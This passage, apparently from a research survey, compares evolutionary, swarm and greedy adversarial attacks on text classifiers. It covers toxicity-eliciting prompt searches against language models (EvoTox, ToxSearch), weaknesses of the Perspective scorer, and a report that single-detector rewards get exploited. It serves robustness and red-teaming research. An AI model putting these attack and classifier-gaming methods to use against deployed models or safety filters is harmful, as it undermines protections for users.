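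Perspective has several known errors that a search could exploit. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They report that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text. Shelar and Desell allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens in one of their 2026 experiments, so unless they split the responses, the search selected for toxicity only in the first 501 characters of each one.

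Early tests by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, also found that harmless sentences could score as toxic just for naming an identity, such as being gay. Corbo and colleagues found that EvoTox most often selected rephrasings that asked for racist or homophobic content, and took this to show where the target models were weakest. If Perspective still scores mentions of social groups too highly, some of that pattern could come from the classifier.

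Toxicity also differs from harm. In Shelar and Desell's examples, a question about whether Abraham Lincoln held racist beliefs scored 0.11, while a request for help with discriminating against particular groups scored 0.02. Perspective rates only the response, and only for rude or hostile language, so a polite answer that gives dangerous help can score near zero. A search guided by this score will tend to miss such answers.

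Human ratings can show whether high-scoring responses are actually toxic. Corbo and colleagues asked 30 psychologists and psychotherapists to rate responses from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Responses to the starting prompts averaged 1.6 and responses to the evolved prompts averaged 4.5, so Perspective's errors alone do not explain EvoTox's high scores. The raters were all Western European and agreed only moderately. The ToxSearch study did not include human ratings.

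Using several judges may also help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that the score was exploited more when a single detector supplied the reward than when the judging instructions varied. It used reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary search also selects for whatever raises the score. A check that takes less compute is to rescore the final elites with a classifier that the search never used.

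Even an accurate score may change over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a standard set of prompts after Google had updated Perspective without notice, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026. Nobody will then be able to rerun ToxSearch with its original fitness function. Using OpenAI's moderation model, as the November study did, does not solve this problem, because OpenAI can change the version behind the name that Shelar and Desell used.

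## What population size, crossover and mutation contribute

The text attacks covered so far use very different population sizes, crossovers and mutations. The table below compares the settings of the main ones with those of two others. *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019) introduced the improved genetic algorithm (IGA), a modified version of the 2018 attack. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) used a small genetic algorithm to change the explanation of a classifier's label without changing the label itself.

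| System | Population | Generations | Crossover | Mutation | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic attack | 60 | up to 20 | uniform, every child | best of 4 substitutes for one word, every child | none |
| IGA (2019) | one text per word | no value given | single-point, every child | best synonym for one word, every child | none |
| Particle swarm (2019) | 60 | up to 20 | copies words from the best texts, 20% to 80%* | one word, less often as edits accumulate* | none |
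| Label-only genetic attack (2020) | 30 | up to 100 | uniform | original word first, then the best synonym | none |
| NSGA-II text attack (2020) | 64 | up to 60 | single-point | synonym, rewrite or typos | none |
| HydraText (2021) | one text per number of changed words | until the limit | none | three edits to one parent | 6,000 |
| Burger and Walter (2025) | 10 | up to 10 | single-point | best replacements found, every child | none |
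| EvoTox (2025) | 1 | 10 | none | five rephrasings | 50 |
| ToxSearch (2025) | starts at 100 and grows* | 50 | two kinds, every pair of parents | ten kinds, every parent | none |
| OASIS (2026) | 30 | 10 | order-preserving, 85% | swap or replace, 20% | 1,000 per text |

An asterisk marks a setting that the developers tuned or changed after trials. The others are the values they used.

Alzantot and colleagues fixed the population at 60 texts and the search at 20 generations, and report no tuning. Zang and colleagues copied both numbers for their particle swarm, as did Yoo and colleagues for their benchmark. As a result, much of the evidence on population methods comes from this one pair of values. Zang and colleagues did tune the swarm's other settings on validation data, but they ran the rival attacks at the recommended settings, which may favour the swarm. Burger and Walter chose ten texts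 and ten generations because they did not have the computing time for much more.

### The query cost of the 2018 attack

A full run of the 2018 attack takes just under 5,000 queries if the program reuses Perturb's scores as fitness. If it instead queries each text in the population again, a run of $G$ generations with $S$ texts and $K$ queries per call to Perturb takes

$$Q = SK + G\,[(S-1)K + S]$$

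With $S = 60$, $K = 4$ and $G = 20$, this is 240 + 20 × (236 + 60), or 6,160 queries.

In the published pseudocode, the loop breeds a last generation and then ends without checking it, so a failed run wastes its final 236 queries. The first generation also repeats queries, because all 60 Perturb calls start from the original text and Perturb always returns the same edit for the same word. If a review has 50 replaceable words and each is equally likely to be chosen, 60 calls edit only about 35 different words, and the other 25 calls produce duplicates. A program that stored past answers would need about 140 queries for this generation instead of 240.

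The TextAttack toolkit stores the model's outputs and the results of its filters in this way. Morris and colleagues report that this alone makes the 2018 attack run five times faster, though the saving in queries may differ from the saving in time. Comparing query counts across programs still requires care, because some may store past answers and others may not. Shelar and Desell avoid the problem in their November 2026 study by limiting the number of unique evaluations.

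### More texts or more generations

At a fixed budget, a larger population leaves fewer generations. These are the numbers of full generations after the first that the 2018 attack could afford with four queries per child and no repeated scoring:

| Population | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 137 |
| 30 | 7 | 42 |
| 60 | 3 | 20 |
| 120 | 1 | 9 |

The number of generations matters because edits accumulate slowly. Without selection, the average text gains at most one changed word per generation. With 60 texts, 1,000 queries allow only three generations, so the average text would have at most four changed words. The 2018 attack changed about 15 words in a 100-word review. Selection speeds up the accumulation, and crossover can by chance combine the edits of two parents, but three generations leave little time for either to help.

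A larger population makes the search more likely to find a useful edit early. If only one of 50 replaceable words affects the classifier, ten random draws include it 18% of the time and 60 draws include it 70% of the time. But a small population gets new draws in every generation, so a population of ten has made about 60 draws after six or seven generations. The lasting benefit of a large population is that it keeps more alternatives. A text with a mediocre score can survive until another edit makes it useful, whereas a population of four may discard it at once.

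The best population size depends on the budget and the selection method. TextHacker worked best with only four texts, while Shelar and Desell had to let the ToxSearch population grow.

### How crossover changes the number of edits

Suppose two parents have three edits each, all at different positions. Uniform crossover keeps each of the six edits with a probability of one half, so the child has three on average. The chance of exactly $k$ edits is $\binom{6}{k}/64$:

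| Edits in the child | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.6% | 9.4% | 23.4% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

About a third of the children have more edits than either parent, and another third have fewer. Selection in the 2018 attack tends to favour the children with more edits, while NSGA-II can also use a child with two edits if its score is not much worse.

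Crossover uses no queries, but in the 2018 attack each child then goes through Perturb, which uses four. It takes 64 children on average to get one with all six edits, or 256 queries. An attacker could merge the parents' edits directly and test them with a single query, as long as the parents don't have different substitutes for the same word. Random crossover also samples smaller combinations of the edits, some of which may work just as well. However, the 2018 attack never scores these combinations on their own, because Perturb edits every child first. A good combination can therefore score badly if Perturb draws a word for which every substitute lowers the score.

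Crossover can also produce fewer new texts as the texts in the population become more similar. If two parents differ at $d$ positions, it can produce $2^d$ different texts, including the two parents.

### Single-point crossover in the improved genetic algorithm

Like the NSGA-II text attack of 2020, IGA uses single-point crossover, so which edits a child inherits depends heavily on their positions. Suppose that, in a 100-word review, one parent has edits at words 5, 20 and 35, and the other at words 60, 75 and 90. If the child gets its opening from the first parent, it keeps all six edits when the cut falls after any word from 35 to 59, which covers 25 of the 100 possible cuts. If it gets its opening from the second parent, the same cuts remove all six edits and restore the original review. With the parents in random order, the child therefore has a 12.5% chance of inheriting all six edits,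 eight times as high as with uniform crossover.

But if the edits alternate, with one parent changing words 10, 40 and 70 and the other changing words 25, 55 and 85, no cut can keep more than four of the six edits. Averaged over random positions in a long text, a single cut has a 1 in 140 chance of keeping all six, compared with 1 in 64 for uniform crossover.

Single-point crossover has an advantage when neighbouring edits work together, for example in a two-word phrase. A single cut rarely separates two adjacent words, while uniform crossover separates them half the time. Wang and colleagues chose single-point crossover for a different reason, saying that it better simulates biological crossover. They did not compare the two methods within the same attack. The survey by Roth and colleagues describes both without recommending either.

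IGA differs from the 2018 attack in other ways too. Its first generation contains one text for each word in the original, with that word replaced by its best synonym, which avoids the duplicates described above. It can also replace a word again or restore the original. The number of replacements per position is capped, but the paper does not give the cap. IGA also appears to choose parents at random, without favouring fitter ones. If so, the pressure towards higher scores comes mostly from mutation, because selection only guarantees that the best text survives.

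Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks on 200 texts per model and dataset. Each cell gives accuracy after the attack, then the modification rate.

| Dataset and model | 2018 attack | IGA |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.1%, 9.3% | 0.9%, 6.4% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 2.6%, 10.0% | 0.9%, 5.3% |
| AG News, convolutional network | 24.1%, 10.3% | 21.5%, 12.1% |
| AG News, LSTM | 43.8%, 18.3% | 40.0%, 14.4% |
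| Yahoo, convolutional network | 13.7%, 12.4% | 8.9%, 6.4% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 15.8%, 12.5% | 10.5%, 7.9% |

IGA reduces accuracy more than the baseline does in all six tests and changes fewer words in five. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as three or four texts for the LSTM on IMDB. IGA also changed the first generation, the crossover and the rule on repeated edits together, so we can't tell from the results which change helped. The baseline may also be weaker than the original 2018 attack. Wang and colleagues describe that attack as changing each position only once, but its Perturb step can replace the same word again.

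Some evidence suggests that repeated edits were useful. Wang and colleagues also built a defence that gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Against this defence, replacing a word once often has no effect, but a synonym of its synonym may lie outside the cluster. IGA lowered the defended convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 65.1%, compared with 71.8% for the 2018 attack, although it changed more words (6.3% versus 4.3%). The drawback is that repeated replacements can drift from the original meaning, as Jia and colleagues showed.

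### Mutation as local search

Local search improves a solution by testing small changes to it and keeping the best one. Perturb, the mutation step, does this one word at a time. A genetic algorithm with this kind of mutation is therefore partly a local search and can make progress even if crossover contributes nothing.

Suppose each substitute has an independent 20% chance of raising the score. A random mutation tries one substitute, so it succeeds 20% of the time and takes one query. A guided mutation that tries four substitutes and keeps the best succeeds $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of the time and takes four queries. With the same four queries, the attacker could instead make four children with one random mutation each. At least one would be an improvement 59% of the time, but most of the four would not be. Guided mutation therefore produces fewer children for the same number of queries, but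 each child is more likely to be an improvement.

Guided mutation tests one change at a time, so it can miss a pair of edits that fool the classifier together but don't raise the score individually. A population helps if it keeps both edits, in different texts, long enough for crossover to combine them. This is the best theoretical case for crossover in a text attack, but it requires that such pairs are common and that the edits survive selection before they improve the score.

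### Particle swarm search

Zang and colleagues instead used particle swarm optimisation, a population method from 1995. It moves a set of candidates, called particles, through the search space, pulling each one towards the best position it has reached and the best position any particle has reached. In the text attack, a position is an edited text and its score is the probability of the target label. Every particle starts as the original text with one random word replaced.

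Each word $d$ in a text has a velocity $v_d$, which determines how likely that word is to change. The algorithm updates it by

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\,[\,I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)\,]$$

where $x_d$ is the current word, $p_d$ the word in the particle's own best text and $g_d$ the word in the best text overall. The weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, so old velocities count for less and less. One round then has three steps:

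1. The particle may move towards its own best text. The probability of this falls from 80% to 20% over the run. If it moves, it copies each word with probability $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$.
2. It may then move towards the best text overall in the same way, with a probability that rises from 20% to 80%.
3. It may mutate. If $m$ is its modification rate, the probability of mutation is $\max(0, 1-2m)$.

The first two steps are close to uniform crossover, except that one parent is always the best text found so far, either by that particle or by the whole swarm. Early on, each particle mostly explores around its own best text, and later they all gather around the swarm's best. The mutation rule limits edits by making a text less likely to mutate as more of its words change, which the 2018 attack does not do. A text with 10% of its words changed mutates 80% of the time, one with 25% changed mutates half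 the time, and one with 50% changed never mutates.

The published formula sets $I$ to 1 when two words match and to −1 when they differ. If a word differs from both best texts for many rounds, its velocity approaches −2 and the chance of copying falls to 12%, so copying is least likely when it would change the text. The signs may be a misprint, since reversing them would raise the chance to 88% and fit the stated aim of moving towards the best texts.

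Zang and colleagues compared the swarm with the 2018 genetic search using the same word lists, drawn from either embeddings or WordNet synonyms. Across three datasets and two models, the swarm had a higher success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.8 points and 6.9 on average. Their six figures for the genetic search with HowNet are identical to those for the swarm with embeddings, probably because of a copying error.

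The swarm also stayed ahead when Zang and colleagues varied the population size and the number of iterations, and its lead was most noticeable when both were small. But the swarm can use many more queries than the genetic algorithm in the same number of iterations. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, each particle considers substitutes for every word before choosing an edit, while the genetic algorithm considers substitutes for only one word.

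### A benchmark with fixed word lists

Yoo and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the word list. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short movie reviews (MR) and SNLI sentence pairs, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. In each of these five cases, they used three sources of substitutes, kept the filters for each source the same across algorithms, and changed each word at most once. They used 500 texts from MR and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

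The comparison includes three methods without crossover. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, makes the best edit and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight texts at each step. Word ranking deletes each word in turn to measure its importance, then replaces the most important words first.

If a text has $W$ words with up to $T$ substitutes each, the number of queries grows as $WT$ for word ranking, $W^2T$ for greedy search and $8W^2T$ for beam search. With a population of $S$ texts and $G$ generations, it grows as $SGT$ for the genetic algorithm and $SGWT$ for the swarm.

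These are the results with no limit on queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Model, dataset, substitutes | Greedy | Beam | Word ranking | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp, embedding | 39.5%, 810 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 33.7%, 189 | 37.6%, 5,098 | 47.2%, 20,279 |
| BERT, Yelp, HowNet | 93.2%, 3,668 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 91.9%, 364 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 96.6%, 62,346 |
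| BERT, Yelp, WordNet | 63.2%, 1,480 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 54.3%, 238 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 74.9%, 28,971 |
| BERT, MR, embedding | 20.6%, 35 | 21.8%, 175 | 17.0%, 29 | 21.8%, 516 | 21.8%, 2,413 |
| BERT, MR, HowNet | 78.6%, 214 | 81.2%, 632 | 53.6%, 59 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 82.4%, 2,039 |
| BERT, MR, WordNet | 59.4%, 69 | 65.8%, 303 | 54.0%, 40 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 65.4%, 2,078 |
| BERT, SNLI, embedding | 19.8%, 7 | 20.1%, 18 | 18.5%, 22 | 20.0%, 78 | 20.1%, 1,248 |
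| BERT, SNLI, HowNet | 87.3%, 77 | 89.4%, 125 | 84.8%, 47 | 89.0%, 477 | 89.1%, 398 |
| BERT, SNLI, WordNet | 49.6%, 19 | 52.6%, 49 | 46.7%, 30 | 52.2%, 250 | 51.9%, 975 |
| LSTM, Yelp, embedding | 53.0%, 682 | 53.5%, 4,516 | 49.1%, 181 | 51.3%, 5,212 | 54.9%, 17,647 |
| LSTM, Yelp, HowNet | 98.2%, 2,611 | 98.6%, 13,643 | 95.2%, 230 | 98.3%, 7,408 | 98.8%, 34,659 |
| LSTM, Yelp, WordNet | 80.0%, 982 | 82.3%, 6,240 | 75.3%, 205 | 78.5%, 7,245 | 84.4%, 17,145 |
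| LSTM, MR, embedding | 38.4%, 29 | 38.6%, 127 | 36.2%, 27 | 39.0%, 375 | 39.0%, 1,592 |
| LSTM, MR, HowNet | 87.6%, 187 | 88.8%, 427 | 80.2%, 50 | 88.6%, 949 | 89.0%, 795 |
| LSTM, MR, WordNet | 74.2%, 59 | 76.0%, 222 | 72.0%, 35 | 76.0%, 730 | 76.6%, 1,179 |

Beam search beats the genetic algorithm in 12 of the 15 tests, ties in two and loses in one, and it uses fewer queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the genetic algorithm is generally worse than beam search and often worse than simple greedy methods. The second conclusion fits only the results on the long Yelp reviews, where greedy search does better in five of six tests. On the short MR and SNLI texts, the genetic algorithm beats greedy search in all nine tests, by an average of 1.9 points, but uses 5 to 15 times as many queries.

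The swarm has the highest success rate on Yelp in every test. Its average lead over beam search is 2.8 points there, but only 0.1 on the shorter texts. The large lead over the genetic search that Zang and colleagues measured on SNLI also disappears here. This is to be expected with very short texts, since every thorough search can find nearly all the edits that work.

#### Population size without crossover

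Greedy search is beam search that keeps only one text, so comparing the two isolates the effect of keeping more texts. Averaged over the 15 tests, going from one text to four raises the success rate by 1.6 points, and going from four to eight adds another 0.5. Going from one text to eight multiplies the number of queries by between 1.6 and 6.8. This is the clearest evidence here on population size, and it suggests that a larger population helps only slightly, with gains that shrink quickly. This result may not fully apply to a genetic algorithm, whose random mutations could make a larger population more useful.

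#### A fairer version of the 2018 control

Yoo and colleagues also tested a search that takes words in random order and gives each its best substitute, which is nearly the same as greedy Perturb, the weak control from 2018. The genetic algorithm, with a population of 60 texts, beats this search by about nine points on average. Its lead in the 2018 experiment was much larger, at 45 points, although the word lists and limits differ. Against ordinary greedy search, the average lead shrinks to 0.4 points. On these tests, most of the genetic algorithm's advantage over random order therefore disappears when a single-text search chooses well which words to replace.

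On texts that every method in the benchmark attacked successfully, the genetic algorithm changed more words than greedy search in all 15 tests. Against BERT on Yelp with embeddings, for instance, it changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 3.4% for greedy search, 3.2% for beam search and 6.6% for the swarm. These results don't support Alzantot and colleagues' earlier argument that a population helps a search succeed with fewer modifications.

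#### Limited queries

In a separate comparison, Yoo and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and up to 3,000 on the shorter datasets. On Yelp and MR, word ranking led at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. On SNLI, word ranking had less of an advantage because it first deletes each word, which uses queries that could have tested substitutes. Yoo and colleagues recommend word ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or the swarm otherwise.

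The benchmark is a limited test of evolution because it uses only the 2018 settings for the genetic algorithm, and a population of 60 is a poor choice when queries are scarce. Its crossover is also weaker than the original because a child must pass the same filters as any other text. If 20 attempts fail to produce one that does, the child is a copy of one parent, so crossover may often do nothing when the filters are strict.

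### Genetic search for unstable explanations (2025)

Burger and Walter tested a case where greedy search may be less suitable. They attacked LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's prediction. LIME repeatedly deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple model whose weights rank the words by importance. The attack replaces words to change this ranking without changing the classifier's label.

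The genetic algorithm keeps the better half of its ten texts as parents, recombines them by single-point crossover and mutates every child. The mutation is a much longer local search than Perturb. It picks a position, tests replacements, keeps any that improve on the best so far and repeats until it succeeds or runs out of positions. The greedy search instead goes through the words in an order based on their importance to the classifier.

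The genetic algorithm took about 3.5 times as long per text as greedy search. Burger and Walter used 20 texts from each of two datasets, tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms averaging 29. They defined success in 36 ways, combining nine measures of similarity between explanations with four thresholds. Over both datasets, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate in 40 of the 72 comparisons, a lower one in 14 and the same in 18. Some gaps were large. With one measure at the strictest threshold, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 35% of the symptom texts and greedy search on 4%. With another measure at the same threshold, greedy search succeeded on 65% of the tweets and the genetic algorithm on 53%.

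The paper mainly aimed to find the fewest changes that would alter an explanation, and the genetic algorithm's benefit is less clear on that measure. In the comparison where the genetic algorithm had a 35% success rate and greedy search had 4%, their average modification rates were 14% and 15%. The smallest number of changes was three for the genetic algorithm and seven for greedy search, but the seven probably comes from a single success, since greedy search succeeded on only 4% of a small set of texts.

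The two searches may not have attacked the same texts. On tweets, nearly all of the genetic algorithm's success rates are multiples of 1/17, while those of greedy search are multiples of 1/20. On symptom texts, they are multiples of 1/20 and 1/23, respectively. One text changes a success rate by about five percentage points, so small differences mean little. The genetic algorithm's advantage could also come from running its long mutation many times. A better control would restart greedy search with random word orders for the same length of time.

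### Tests without crossover

Alzantot, Wang, Zang, Yoo, Burger and their co-authors all tested complete search algorithms. None of these five studies removed crossover, or the swarm's copying step, alone, and none compared several crossover rates. The OASIS ablation by Chen and colleagues doesn't isolate crossover either, because it replaces all of NSGA-II with random search.

Indirect evidence suggests that mutation contributes more than crossover. When Yu and colleagues put parts of the 2020 label-only attack into TextHacker, changing the mutation mattered more than changing the crossover. HydraText achieved high success rates without crossover, and in ToxSearch the two crossover operators produced the fewest new prompts per attempt. But each of these systems has its own edits and selection rules, so we can't tell from these results how much worse the 2018 attack would perform without crossover.

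Running the 2018 attack with and without crossover would test this directly. Crossover uses no queries, so both versions would use the same number per generation. If crossover helps by combining compatible edits, the gap between the versions should be largest on long reviews that need many changes. It should be close to zero on SNLI hypotheses, where a 25% limit allows only two changes.

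## Whether measured perturbation cost matches human judgement

An evolutionary attack can select only for what its objectives measure. These usually measure perturbation cost by modification rate and semantic similarity, both of which can miss a change that any reader would notice.

Liu and colleagues show how three attacks fooled BERT on the negative review "as saccharine as it is disposable". HydraText replaced "disposable" with "expendable", which keeps the insult. The 2020 label-only genetic attack chose "usable" and the particle swarm chose "convenient", both of which sound more like faint praise. All three edits change one word in six, so they have the same modification rate. Suppose "expendable" lowered BERT's probability for "negative" to 40% and "convenient" lowered it to 20%. If NSGA-II minimised this probability and the modification rate, "convenient" would dominate "expendable".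 Such mistakes are likely, because a good sentiment classifier should react most strongly to words that change the sentiment.

Semantic similarity is supposed to catch these edits, but a single word has little influence on the embedding of a long text. Take a toy encoder that averages the vectors of a text's $n$ words, and suppose these vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of zero to one another. If an attack replaces one word with another whose cosine similarity to it is $c$, the similarity between the two texts is

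$$1 - \frac{1-c}{n}$$

Replacing one word with a completely unrelated one ($c = 0$) leaves a similarity of 0.99 in a 100-word review and 0.875 in an eight-word sentence. Real encoders also use context, but a fixed threshold can still be too lenient for long texts and too strict for short ones.

Whether a change of meaning matters depends on the task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item, and calls the edit subtle. The edit is fair against a topic classifier because the item's topic stays the same, but it might not be fair against a fact-checking system, because the Senate is only one chamber of Congress.

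### Human studies by the attacks' developers

Several developers checked their texts with human judges, but they asked different questions.

| Study | Judges and texts | Label result | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 20 volunteers, 100 IMDB reviews | 92.3% of responses gave the original label | difference from the original: 2.23, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different) |
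| Maheshwary and colleagues | number of judges not stated, a quarter of the adversarial texts | 96% of IMDB texts and 92% of SNLI texts kept their label | similarity: 0.93 and 0.90 out of 1 |
| Mathai and colleagues | 34 computer science students and researchers, 831 data points | 94% gave both versions the same label | 85% saw the same meaning; naturalness 3.2 out of 5, against 3.5 for originals |
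| Liu and colleagues | five movie fans, short reviews (MR) | valid texts: HydraText 77.78%, particle swarm 66.67%, label-only genetic attack 62.96% | naturalness: 3.59, 3.18 and 2.96 out of 5 |

Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. In the study by Mathai and colleagues, 94% of answers gave the original and adversarial texts the same label, and 85% gave them the same meaning. If both figures cover the same answers, at least 9% of answers gave the two texts the same label but not the same meaning. The paper's abstract also misstates the 94% as a finding that users could not distinguish the original from the adversarial text, which the study did not test. A reader can call two film reviews negative and still notice that one says "cumbersome" and the other "burdensome".

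The similarity rating of 2.23 is only slightly on the similar side of the scale's midpoint, 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference between their adversarial texts and the originals as small.

The HydraText result is hard to assess because the sample size is unclear. Liu and colleagues mention 400 texts, but the reported percentages are not possible with 400 per attack. They correspond to 21, 18 and 17 texts out of 27, or the same fractions of a multiple of 27. HydraText's lead over the swarm would be three texts if each attack had 27, but 15 if each had 135 (about 400 in total), which would be much better evidence. Liu and colleagues also settled each label by majority vote, so a text that misled two of the five volunteers still counted as fully valid.

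The human ratings that Maheshwary and colleagues collected do not match their automatic similarity measure. For their adversarial texts against BERT, the average encoder similarity was 0.89 on IMDB but only 0.45 on SNLI, while the human ratings were almost the same on both. Either the encoder scores short sentences too low, as in the toy case, or the judges were too generous towards sentences that differed by a word or two.

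### Thresholds set from human ratings (2020)

The wording of the question can make judges lenient. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. The researchers therefore showed crowd workers both versions with the differences highlighted and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers proposed a minimum average of 4 for a valid text.

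For each attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful texts. The 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70 and the greedy attack TextFooler 3.28. The genetic attack's score is consistent with the 92.3% that Alzantot and colleagues found for it, since a review can lose much of its meaning and remain clearly negative. However, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

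LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. Across 3,115 texts from both attacks, errors like "a grates, lanky flick", with "a" before a plural, rose from 20 to 294. Workers asked whether short reviews were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time on a mix of originals and TextFooler's texts, compared with 50% for guessing.

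#### How far success rates fell

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler, TFAdjusted, with the same search but new limits:

1. **Words.** Workers judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on their answers, the minimum similarity between word vectors rose from 0.5 to 0.9.
2. **Sentences.** With the new word limit in place, the attack generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts per threshold, and at 0.98 they agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning.
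3. **Grammar.** The attack rejected any edit that added an error according to LanguageTool.

The table gives results against BERT, including tests in which Morris and colleagues removed one limit from TFAdjusted. MNLI contains sentence pairs like SNLI's, but from more varied sources.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
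| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Success without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Success without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, while the meaning ratings rose to about 4. Most of the fall comes from the word limit. Without that limit, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews despite the 0.98 sentence threshold, slightly more often than the original TextFooler. On the much shorter MR reviews, it succeeded on 52.9% with the same threshold. This fits the toy calculation, in which a sentence threshold barely restricts edits to a long text. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two percentage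 points.

The thresholds also reject some good edits. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which few readers would object to, but TFAdjusted found no acceptable edit for that review. TFAdjusted's low success rates may therefore make BERT look more robust than it is. The thresholds are stricter than necessary for someone who only needs the label to stay the same, and Morris and colleagues say that some uses call for looser limits.

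They also compared greedy and genetic search on MR under identical limits. With TextFooler's looser limits, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts and genetic search on 95.0%. With the strict limits, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. Switching the search algorithm therefore changed the success rate by one to four percentage points, while switching the limits changed it by more than 80. Genetic search used 42 times as many queries as greedy search under the looser limits and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

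Invalid texts may also harm a model trained on them, because they carry the wrong label. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to BERT's training data, accuracy on unedited reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 TFAdjusted texts did not lower it. But the TextFooler set was also about nine times as large, so the difference in size could explain this result instead of the difference in quality. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

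### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In their study of LBA, the 2026 attack that searches without a population, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label texts from five label-only attacks on BERT. The study used 50 texts per attack on each dataset and limited the attacks to 100 queries per text on MR and 700 on IMDB. In the table below, the "measured" cells give the modification rate and semantic similarity, both from a larger sample, and the "human" columns give the volunteers' average accuracy.

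| Attack | MR, measured | MR, human | IMDB, measured | IMDB, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 genetic attack | 27.2%, 0.75 | 62.8% | 19.9%, 0.85 | 64.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2%, 0.85 | 65.2% | 14.0%, 0.90 | 88.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9%, 0.84 | 66.0% | 10.0%, 0.94 | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0%, 0.84 | 67.5% | 10.9%, 0.92 | 86.9% |
| LBA | 12.4%, 0.87 | 70.4% | 3.9%, 0.98 | 90.6% |

On both datasets, the automatic measures match the volunteers' judgement of the best and worst attacks, but they are less informative about those in between. On IMDB, LBA changed less than a third as many words as HQA-Attack, but the volunteers' accuracy on its texts was only 2.3 points higher.

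The genetic attack's result on IMDB is far below the 96% its developers reported, probably because of the query limit. The attack changed 3.1% of the words in the original experiments, but here it ran out of queries with 19.9% still changed. A human rating of an attack therefore applies only to the query budget that produced the texts.

Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, on texts generated under a tighter query budget. It gave the correct label to 66.2% of LBA's MR texts, compared with 91.5% of the unedited ones. The gap was much smaller on IMDB, at 91.9% compared with 93.3%. On AG News, GPT-4o labelled 87.4% of LBA's texts correctly but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understood. There is no comparable figure for unedited news, so it's unclear how much the edits lowered the 15.5%.

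GPT-4o is a fallible judge because the same kind of edit can fool it. Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model directly and changed its label on 71.7% of MR texts with at most 50 queries each. If GPT-4o mislabels an edited text, the edit may have changed the meaning or may only have fooled the model.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of adversarial texts on naturalness, meaning and grammar, without telling it which attack produced each text. It used 166 cases in which all three attacks had succeeded. Using the same cases makes the comparison fairer, but the model could prefer one text even if neither was acceptable.

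The largest gap between automatic and human scores comes from a beam search. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that takes replacement words from a masked language model and can also delete words. On a fact-checking task, the attack made an adversarially trained classifier misclassify practically every text. The altered texts averaged 0.84 out of 1 on BLEURT, a model trained to score how close two texts are in meaning.

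By contrast, human judges at a shared competition found that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. All the sampled texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted the adversarially trained classifier. In one, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Fazla and colleagues explain that the search picked whichever word changed the classifier's output most, whether or not it made sense. The method used BLEURT only at the end, to choose among the texts that had already succeeded.

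### Better measures and more objectives

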